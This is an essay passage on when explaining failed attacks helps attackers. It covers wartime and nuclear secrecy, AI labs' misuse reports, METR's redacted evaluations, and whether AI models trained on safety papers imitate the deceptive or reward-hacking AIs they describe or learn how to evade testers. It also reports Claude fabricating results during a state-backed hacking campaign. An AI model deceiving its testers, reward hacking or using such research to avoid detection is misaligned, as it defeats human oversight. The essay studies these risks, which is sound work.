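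Argentina had other ways to find out that its bombs were failing. Its pilots could sometimes see a bomb strike a ship that then sailed on, and a bomb had passed through HMS *Glasgow* on 12 May, before the landings. On 23 May two bombs lodged in HMS *Antelope*. One exploded while a disposal team was working on it, and a photograph of the explosion appeared around the world. Anyone who knew that the bombs were failing could look up how long they took to arm.

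Argentine technicians reportedly modified some bombs during the fighting. On 8 June aircraft set fire to the landing ship *Sir Galahad*, killing about 50 people, and some writers attribute this to the repair. But four bombs hit HMS *Plymouth* the same day and none went off properly. The repair was at best incomplete, and it may have had nothing to do with the BBC.

The reports probably saved the Argentines a few days at most, but that could still matter because only 24 days passed between the first landings and the Argentine surrender. A repair made five days sooner would have been in use for an extra fifth of that time. The British public could do very little with the information before the war ended. Woodward may therefore have exaggerated the broadcasts' effect and still have been right that the BBC should have waited.

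### Why the Department of Energy does not correct mistakes

Nuclear weapons secrets may stay dangerous for decades, whereas a wartime censor can often release a story after a few weeks. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for making and maintaining American nuclear weapons, has a standing rule that restricts what its staff may say when somebody publishes a nuclear secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) forbids people with access to nuclear secrets to "confirm or expand upon" the accuracy of the published information, or to reveal whether it is secret. A leak does not automatically end the secrecy, but officials will consider lifting it if the leak is credible enough.

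The Department's bulletin *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as anything that would help an outsider find the secret or confirm that it is genuine. Staff may read a published article that contains secrets, but may not mark the accurate passage. They may collect articles about nuclear weapons, but not only the ones containing secrets, because that collection would show others what to read. They may not reveal that the Department is reviewing a document. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rule may face penalties ranging from discipline at work to criminal prosecution.

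Officials can reveal a secret by confirming true claims, which is the bulletin's stated concern, but also by denying false ones. Suppose there are ten published claims about how a device works, exactly one is right, and a reader has no idea which. Each claim has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If an official truthfully denies one, each of the others has a 1 in 9 chance. After five denials the chance is 1 in 5, and after nine the reader knows the answer, even though the official never discussed the true claim.

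The saving in work is easy to calculate. If testing a claim takes a year and the reader tests n claims in random order, the right one turns up after an average of

(n + 1) / 2 years.

That is 5.5 years for ten claims and 5 for nine, so each denial saves the reader half a year on average. A reader who already thinks one claim is more likely than the rest gains more when an official denies that claim, and less when the official denies an implausible one.

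An official who denied the nine false claims and said "no comment" only about the true one would reveal the secret even faster, so the official has to leave the false claims uncorrected to protect it. The bulletin warns that selective use of "no comment" can confirm a secret, and recommends answering any question on a secret subject with "We do not comment on this type of information."

Explaining a denial reveals more than the denial alone. If the official says that a claim is wrong because it relies on a certain principle, and four of the other claims rely on it too, the reader can rule out all five. The chance that each remaining claim is true rises from 10% to 20%. Publishing why an attack failed can narrow an attacker's search in the same way, unless the attacker already knows that the other approaches with the same flaw fail.

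The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because nobody researching a real secret starts with a short list that is certain to contain the answer. If there are a thousand possibilities, ruling out one hardly helps. If none of the published claims is right, ruling them all out shows only that the answer lies elsewhere. Denials are most useful to a reader who has already narrowed the possibilities to a few.

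Silence can also harm the public. For decades, swindlers have offered a supposed nuclear ingredient called red mercury, and some buyers have believed them. In 2004 a spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, said that it did not exist. An official who strictly followed the American policy might have had to say nothing. Yet the denial revealed very little, since no serious weapons programme was likely to be relying on red mercury. It may have kept a few would-be terrorists from wasting money, but it also helped police and journalists recognise a fraud.

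The Department allows exceptions when an official needs to speak to protect safety, public health or the environment. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids officials to keep information secret just to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. But outsiders will have trouble telling whether an official is protecting weapons secrets or someone's reputation if the answer is the same either way.

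The policy remains in force, but its future is slightly less certain than before. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the regulations containing the policy to expire after five years unless the Department renewed them. The Department withdrew that rule in July after objections, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal could still have the same effect.

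### The *Progressive* case

An official who wants a court to stop a publication can't refuse to comment on it. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had put the article together from public sources, interviews and visits to factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to forbid publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March.

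To win, the government had to convince the judge that the article contained real secrets. It submitted the details under seal so that the public could not learn which passages were accurate. The editors had no security clearances, so they could not read the evidence against their article. Their lawyers could obtain clearances, but could not then discuss what they had read with their clients.

The government could not seal the fact that it was suing. Suppose a foreign scientist had thought the article 20% likely to be right about something important, and expected the government to sue in 90% of cases where such an article was right but only 5% where it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the lawsuit would have raised the scientist's estimate to

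(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%.

These numbers are made up, but a lawsuit by the American government was plainly a better endorsement than a small magazine could have gotten any other way.

The government had offered to help remove the sensitive parts of the article, but the editors refused. Removing them might not have worked anyway, because several people already had copies of the draft. Anyone who compared it with the published version would have seen exactly which passages the government considered sensitive.

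Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let just anyone build one, which takes a large industry and many skilled people. It was sensible to focus on how much time the article would save a capable reader. But Morland had assembled it without access to secrets, and a medium-sized country would presumably have had physicists who could read the same sources.

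The lawsuit also encouraged other people to look for the secret. Some found relevant official reports that the government had released by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

Nobody seems to have shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. The government would probably have done better to ignore it, leaving readers with one more amateur theory and nothing official to support it. This was harder to see in March 1979, when the government had to choose between drawing attention to the article and letting the magazine print all of it.

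American officials could face the same choice again. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary of Energy can still classify information that private citizens have worked out for themselves. The Department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. Readers would still learn from it that somebody outside the government had worked out something worth hiding.

### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

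The American government has also published nuclear information deliberately. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US Army released an official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to set a limit on what its scientists could say in public. According to *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2016), Groves guarded the technical details but let the report reveal which methods of producing the bomb's nuclear material had worked, because he expected newspapers to report that anyway.

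Some critics at the time thought he had it backwards, because anyone who knew which methods worked could skip the others and would discover the details along the way. The report ruled out several of the ten claims at once.

The writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn later gave an example of how much a capable person could work out from a general description. He had read the report in a Soviet prison camp and, after his transfer to a Moscow prison, lectured about it to his cellmates from memory. One cellmate, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, was an expert on radiation but had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the atomic bomb. Solzhenitsyn wrote that Timofeev-Ressovsky filled in some of the parts that Solzhenitsyn himself had forgotten or not understood. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's book with some caution, but the story is plausible.

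The Army printed only about 1,000 copies of the first edition of the Smyth Report, and Princeton University Press published a second edition in September 1945. The second edition omitted a sentence disclosing that an unforeseen side effect had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, Washington, from operating. Groves had regarded this as a borderline secret, and the sentence could have warned another country about the problem before its own engineers ran into it.

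The sentence appears word for word in the Russian translation, which was based mainly on the Princeton edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report closely. Wellerstein treats the episode as a typical case of secrecy attracting attention.

Kramish's comparison is good evidence that the Soviets had the sentence, but weaker evidence that the deletion made them notice it. A careful translator with both editions would have restored any missing sentence, important or not. The translator may not have needed the first edition, because Gene Dannen, a reader of Wellerstein's article, found the sentence in his own copies of the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint.

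## AI safety research: what laboratories and evaluators publish or hold back

Groves was deciding how much to reveal about a project that had already succeeded. AI companies and outside evaluators make similar decisions about systems still in development, and they have more kinds of reader to worry about. Criminals might learn how to misuse a model, and rival companies how to build a stronger one. The models themselves are also trained on much of what researchers put online.

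### What researchers gain by explaining failures

Many explanations in this field carry little risk. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into pieces people can interpret. Many groups were working on these tools. The team found that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests, and said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Other groups could read this before spending another year on the same approach, and it is hard to see how an attacker could have used it.

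Publication also lets outsiders challenge a false alarm. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined studies that reported AI models scheming against their developers. They compared these studies to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into anecdotes. The comparison may be unfair to some of the studies, but readers can judge that because the original researchers had described their experiments.

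A mistaken claim that a model is safe is harder to correct, because the company making it usually holds most of the evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI speeding up AI research and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Publishing these objections could help Anthropic design a better survey without helping anyone carry out an attack.

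### MIRI and Conjecture

Secrecy makes more sense when an explanation might help someone build more powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had published mathematical work on AI safety for years. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so most new results would stay internal unless it specifically decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). MIRI was trying to replace vague ideas about AI with clear ones, which it called deconfusion, and clearer ideas could help careless developers as well as careful ones. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without having to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish.

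In December 2020 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that the research programme had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI has said little about what its researchers tried or why it did not work, so a group with a similar idea cannot tell whether it is about to repeat MIRI's work. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

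MIRI's secrecy may have served a purpose even though the programme failed, because research that fails to make AI safe can still produce ideas that would make AI more powerful. But nobody outside MIRI can tell whether it found such ideas, and donors had very little evidence for judging the work while it was going on.

Secrecy also made the work harder. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, wrote in 2021 that managers had told staff not to ask one another what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Staff were supposed to go through an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. That rule would make it hard for a researcher to learn that a colleague had already tried something and failed.

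Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, tried to write down rules that others could copy. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) mainly covered information that would bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. The policy sorted projects into secret, private and public, and made named people responsible for who could see what. Researchers at several other organisations commented on it before Conjecture published it. A reader on an online forum complained that it described a procedure without saying how to tell whether an idea was hazardous, which it left mostly to the judgement of project leaders and a coordinator.

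Conjecture does not seem to have publicly reported how well the policy worked. In 2023 it published only an outline of its main research plan, cognitive emulation, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the company was protecting a good idea or had not yet worked one out.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose judgement should count. Suppose ten researchers know of a harmful finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose that nobody should share a finding that a colleague considers hazardous, even if they disagree. Critics ask why they should defer to someone uninvolved in the work. The arithmetic also supports the critics, because if each of the ten has a 10% chance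 of wrongly thinking a harmless finding dangerous, the proposed rule suppresses it about 65% of the time. A majority vote would avoid most mistakes of both kinds if the ten judged independently, but researchers who read the same forums probably don't judge independently.

### Company reports on misuse

AI companies regularly publish accounts of people who misused their models, including attempts that fell short. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. But it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called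 this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators learned nothing new from this diagnosis, since they had been doing the checking. They could not repair the cause, which lay in the model, so they could only check more carefully or wait for a better model. Attackers whose jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate are in much the same position. As with Fogh's post about Intel's processors, an imitator would probably have been more interested in the report's positive finding, that a small team could hand most of a campaign to an AI model.

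Defenders learned that such campaigns were possible and that the AI's mistakes were slowing them down, but they got little they could use directly. Kevin Beaumont, whose decoy computers had crashed in the BlueKeep attacks, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and other traces that let a company check whether the same intruder has been in its network. Publishing these traces would also have shown the operators what to change. But the operators already had good reason to change them, because they knew from their closed accounts that Anthropic had caught them.

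OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff produced much of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

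Those internal reports let OpenAI see what the operators thought they had achieved, although people reporting to a boss have reasons to exaggerate, as Asahara's followers did. Still, some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. OpenAI gave the campaign its second-highest rating for impact, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. The Iranians placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

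OpenAI's report was much more useful to defenders than to the operators. Editors could look for the invented journalists in their archives, and the research centre's employees could find out who was paying them. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that nobody had previously attributed some of this activity to Russia. The Iranians could already see that few people were answering their comments. The Russians may have learned that OpenAI had read their internal reports, and they could write the next ones with a model that runs on their own computers. That would not restore the centre's value, which depended on nobody knowing who ran it.

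Readers can also learn more from a company's later reports together than from any one alone. An index of research on malicious software lists 37 numbered groups under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A reader of that many cases can start to see what the company notices and, by elimination, what it may miss. But such reports include only cases the company caught, so the reader still can't tell whether a missing method escaped notice or was never tried.

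### Rules for reporting flaws

AI companies write reports about other people's misuse of their systems. When an outsider finds a flaw, the usual difficulty is reaching someone who can fix it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI lacks the kind of reporting system that software security built over decades. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and asked companies to accept reports about many kinds of harmful behaviour, not only security holes. Under their proposal, companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow reasonable rules, and a shared centre would send each report to everyone whose systems it affects.

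This is coordinated disclosure for AI models. The shared centre matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If the researcher tells only one company, the rest stay exposed, and that company's fix or announcement may reveal the method. But telling more companies makes a leak more likely, a problem Intel's partners also had with Meltdown. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 23% with 5 recipients and 64% with 20.

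A delay does little to protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues' proposal would still help companies that run such models for customers, because those companies can add their own filters.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, gives broader advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It recommends that authors discuss the harm their work might lead to, and that research managers consider such harm early in a project and praise staff who point out problems. It also asks conferences and journals to consider possible harm in peer review, with a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

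The advice to review a project early is good because, as Lewis and colleagues say of biology, a researcher badly wants to publish after a year's work, and colleagues may already know the result. The advice to discuss possible harm is harder to apply to a failed attack, because a list of ways to adapt the attack also helps attackers. Reviewers could read the full discussion in private and let the author publish a shorter version.

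### What evaluators may publish

Some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so companies now show it to outsiders who publish their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has given a team from METR access much like an employee's, and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

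The terms for what evaluators may publish have changed over the past year or so. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out, including longer extracts from the model's written reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions. That October, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. By the following spring, METR was judging Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons (METR, 2026).

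METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October 2026. When Anthropic engaged the reviewers, it could still block publication. It removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR may disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depend on the redacted parts.

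The stronger power over redactions led to no redactions, while the weaker one soon led to a great many. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later METR team saw far more of the company's private data, so there was more that Anthropic would want to remove.

### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first big test of the new terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

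METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

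The remaining uncertainty is large enough to matter to a government. A dangerous ability that is two years away at the old pace would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, in a year at twice the pace and in eight months at three times. The public measurements do not settle which pace is right. METR measured 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included every developer's models. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less specialised for test questions than other companies' models.

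Readers choosing between those explanations have to trust METR's judgement, because METR has seen evidence they haven't. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. An outsider with a different background might interpret it better, but the redactions prevent outsiders from trying. The chance of getting that kind of help was most of what researchers gained by publishing in the earlier examples.

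Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still a serious one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that they covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from getting faster. Such an analysis is a kind of diagnosis, and a rival could use it to decide where to invest. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast therefore have a reason to want it kept private, even though it is also evidence of how worried they should be.

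The same reason does not apply to everything Anthropic left out of its public statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording seems unlikely to have helped a rival build anything.

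The difference in wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public would have had much less reason to ask whether they had crossed it if METR had not had access to the private version.

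Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence, and competitors would not see it if lawmakers kept it secret. Anthropic could also agree to release redacted passages after a fixed delay, since details of how it sped up research in 2026 will probably be of little use to a rival a few years later.

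OpenAI began its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will each examine part of its work. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at the company, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the group expects to publish, much as researchers do when they register a trial.

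The right to describe the limits matters because the access is in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of groups but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, readers of Apollo's eventual report will know to ask how much it was able to see, a warning that an official bound by the Department of Energy's "no comment" policy could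 not have given them.

### When the reader is an AI model

Redactions keep information from people, but published research can also reach AI models through their training data. If a paper explains how a model tried to deceive its testers and how they caught it, later models trained on that paper might pick up the behaviour simply because it describes AI models behaving that way. A model that already had some tendency to deceive might also learn what gave the earlier one away and avoid the same mistake.

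Experiments provide good evidence that models pick up behaviour from descriptions of it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text stating that an invented chatbot answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When asked to act as that chatbot, the model could answer in German. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Models trained on documents describing Claude as prone to cheating became more likely to cheat, although further standard training removed the most serious cheating.

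Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea from the beginning of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several medium-sized models on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

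Anthropic's 2025 safety document for Claude Opus 4 describes a similar case that happened by accident. An early version of the model sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in a published Anthropic experiment, and mentioned a fictional company from it, because transcripts from the experiment had got into the training data. Anthropic could notice and correct the problem before release partly because it recognised its own experiment.

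One proposed remedy is to mark such texts with a canary string, a unique line of characters that developers can use to identify the page and leave it out of training. People can still read the page, so researchers keep nearly all the benefits that MIRI gave up under its policy. But the marker works only if developers look for it and people who copy the text copy the marker too. In 2024 users found that some leading models could reproduce the best-known canary string. The models may have trained on marked pages, although they could also have learned the string from discussions about it.

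Developers could also filter training data by subject. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that removing text about dangerous biology before training left a model without that knowledge and made it hard for others to restore it. The model lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But it could still use the information if somebody supplied it in a question or through a search tool. Similarly, a model that can search the web could look up a safety paper that had been filtered out of its training data.

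Filters also miss some pages. If 50 web pages discuss a paper and a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that it removes them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A couple of leftover pages may not change a model's tendencies, which probably depend on how often an idea appears in its training data, but a single page may be enough for it to learn a fact.

Some researchers object that filtering these papers out of training data would make models worse at safety research, where their use is growing. A model trained without accounts of past failures would be less able to help researchers avoid them. A developer could train a separate version for trusted researchers, or let them supply the papers when needed, but both options take effort and the separate version would have to be kept secure.

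The case for filtering safety papers out of training data also depends on whether the bigger danger is that models imitate the AIs they read about or that they use what they read to avoid being caught. If it is imitation, science fiction and news stories may matter more than technical papers, and adding better examples to the training data would help without anybody withholding research. Those examples would not stop a capable model from using a factual account of how testers caught its predecessors. Nobody seems to have shown a model doing this with a published paper, though a model that did it well would be hard to catch.

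## What decides whether an explanation helps the attacker

Nobody has caught an AI model using a published safety paper to deceive its testers, so researchers who worry about this have to judge the risk from other fields, and the evidence there is mixed. DarkSide repaired its ransomware a day after an announcement, while Chen's quantum algorithm still has no accepted repair more than two years after he said which step was wrong.

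The table compares the main cases. The column on what would have happened without publication is a matter of judgement in every row.

| Case | What became public | Who used it | Time to repair | Without publication | What defenders gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoDefense | Where the key was | The ransomware's author | About a day | Probably a later repair | Little, since no tool came with the post |
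| DarkSide | A free decryptor | The gang | A day | A repair at some unknown date | Over a dozen rescues, by Bitdefender's count |
| Rhysida | The whole flaw, and a tool | No known user | No dated repair | The flaw had already lasted nine months | Help for victims outside private channels |
| Meltdown | A failed test with two positive findings | One research team | Four months | Intel already knew | One more private report |
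| Chen's algorithm | The step that failed | One researcher | No accepted repair | Two people had found the error separately | The end of a false alarm |
| Simon's algorithm | A gap in the proof, then a refutation | Simon | Revisions within days, no accepted repair | Other specialists were checking the draft | A reason to keep installing new encryption |
| MD5 collisions | The wrong starting values | The attack's inventors | Days | The same correction, at a conference | Years of warning |
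| Boomerang attack | Why some patterns clash | Five cryptographers | Seven years | Perhaps the same advance by others | A tool for designing ciphers |
| BlueKeep | The cause of the crashes, and a fix | Metasploit | Days | Criminals already knew that most attempts failed | Tests that crash fewer servers |
| WannaCry | The kill switch | Unknown people | A day or two | Anyone studying the program could see it | A reason not to block the address |
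| Weak jailbreaks | Why the answers get worse | No known user | Newer models lose less accuracy | The same improvement | Better estimates of risk |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Mostly organisational failings | No known user | None known | Few groups were trying | Lessons for police |
| Depth charges | Settings too shallow | Japan, unproven | Unknown | Japan already had a deeper charge | Comfort for families |
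| Falklands bombs | Bombs not exploding | Argentina, unproven | Days, if at all | Pilots could see it happening | Almost nothing during the war |

### A formula for the added harm

For a single attacker, the harm that publication adds is

added harm = r × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Publishing an explanation adds an expected harm of r(p₁ − p₀)H for each attacker who might read it. Here r is the chance that the attacker reads it, p₁ is the chance that an attacker who has read it repairs the attack, and p₀ is the chance that the same attacker would have repaired it anyway. H is the harm that a working attack does beyond what the faulty one already does. Publishing is worthwhile if the benefit to defenders exceeds the total added harm from all these attackers.

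People often leave out p₀. Bitdefender (2021) answered criticism of its DarkSide announcement by comparing a decryptor to a vaccine against a virus that is likely to mutate. The company argued that withholding the vaccine in the hope of finding every patient individually would be bad policy. But a virus mutates whether or not anyone announces a vaccine, whereas DarkSide apparently changed its program because of the announcement. The comparison assumes that p₁ and p₀ are equal, which is the point in dispute. Bitdefender's argument about the gain is better. Most victims never make an attack public, so private helpers can't know whom to contact.

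Both probabilities also need a deadline. Suppose a gang repairs its program at once if it reads an explanation, and otherwise takes six months on average, with the same chance of finding the repair each month until it succeeds. Its chance of making the repair unaided is about 15% within one month and 86% within a year, so the difference that publication makes shrinks from 85 percentage points to 14. An author who says that the gang "would have found it anyway" may therefore be right, even though publication exposed the public to the repaired program an average of six months earlier.

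Professional ransomware gangs clearly follow what security companies announce, and two repaired their programs within about a day, so r and p₁ are both high. p₀ is much harder to estimate because the evidence, which comes from flaws that researchers kept secret, varies widely. BlackMatter's flaw lasted at most two months after Emsisoft obtained the program. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the consulting firm Unit 221B found weaknesses in Zeppelin, a ransomware program that appeared in December 2019. By mid-2020 the FBI was referring victims to the firm, which helped nearly two dozen organisations before explaining the weaknesses in November 2022. KrebsOnSecurity mentions no repair during that time.

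For Meltdown, the term we know best is p₀, because Horn completed the attack without Fogh's post. Nobody knows whether criminals read the post. Cryptographers have read about the error in Chen's algorithm but have not repaired the algorithm, and it could do harm only on a computer that nobody has built. In the depth-charge case even r is unknown, because no Japanese document shows that anyone saw the story.

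With biological weapons, people have only a rough idea of H. Suppose a technical account of a failed attack has a 10% chance of reaching a group that wants to use it, and raises that group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. If success would kill 100,000 people, the added harm is 0.1 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 10 deaths on average. If the account raises the chance of success by a whole percentage point, the added harm is 100 deaths. A trial as large as Active Site's could not distinguish between those two increases, so the formula can't settle the question here, but it does show that the decision depends on a guess about how much the account raises the group's chance of success.

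### Slips, obstacles and feedback

Attackers can correct a slip as soon as somebody points it out, because they already know how to do the job properly. According to ProPublica, DarkSide had given each victim a different key before it changed its business model, so its programmers only had to restore a method that had already worked. Chen, by contrast, had no earlier correct version of the ninth step to restore. An impossibility result helps an attacker even less, at least within the class of methods it covers.

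But an author may misjudge the kind of fault, as Fogh did when he mistook a race that attackers sometimes win for a lasting obstacle.

Even a well-understood repair may be more work than the attacker wants to do. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams assume that developing an exploit takes a lot of work, however many targets it is used on. They predicted that people who attack in bulk would mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer the easy ones and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. Avoiding work may also explain why nobody made a version of WannaCry with working encryption and no kill switch, although a state with one particular target has less reason to limit its effort.

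Attackers who can see their own failures are more likely to repair them unaided. In 2012 Wosar broke a ransomware program called ACCDFISA, and its author eventually noticed and released a new version. A government that plans to run Chen's algorithm on a future machine gets no such warning, and neither does a beginner who trusts a jailbroken model's advice. But attackers who see that an attack fails don't always learn why, as with the BlueKeep crashes.

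An explanation may do little for an attacker who lacks skill, at least until an AI model or cheaper equipment can replace that skill. Al-Qaeda's leaders knew they needed a specialist and still failed to find a good one.

How much defenders gain from an explanation depends on whether they can act on it. An AI company can change its filters, but the families of submarine crews had no use for knowing how deep Japanese depth charges exploded. Defenders would often have gotten most of the benefit from the conclusion alone. VECT's victims, for example, mainly needed to know that paying would not bring their files back.

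Publication also can't be undone, so an author has reason to wait whenever delay would do defenders little harm. That reason is stronger when an attack could cause permanent harm, such as deaths from an epidemic, than when the victim can recover, as a company can after paying a ransom.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor, wanted to explain why computer security specialists believed "there is no security through obscurity" while the military believed "loose lips sink ships." *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Openness makes sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and military-style secrecy makes sense when it mainly helps attackers. If disclosure would help both sides a lot, defenders can share the information among themselves. If it would help neither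 side much, the information is probably already public, and hiding it achieves little.

He traces much of the difference to how often an attacker can try. An early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the others learn to walk around it. Hackers can test a popular firewall thousands of times and tell one another what they find, so its owner gains little by hiding how it works. A hidden camera keeps working longer because a trespasser can walk past it every night without learning it is there.

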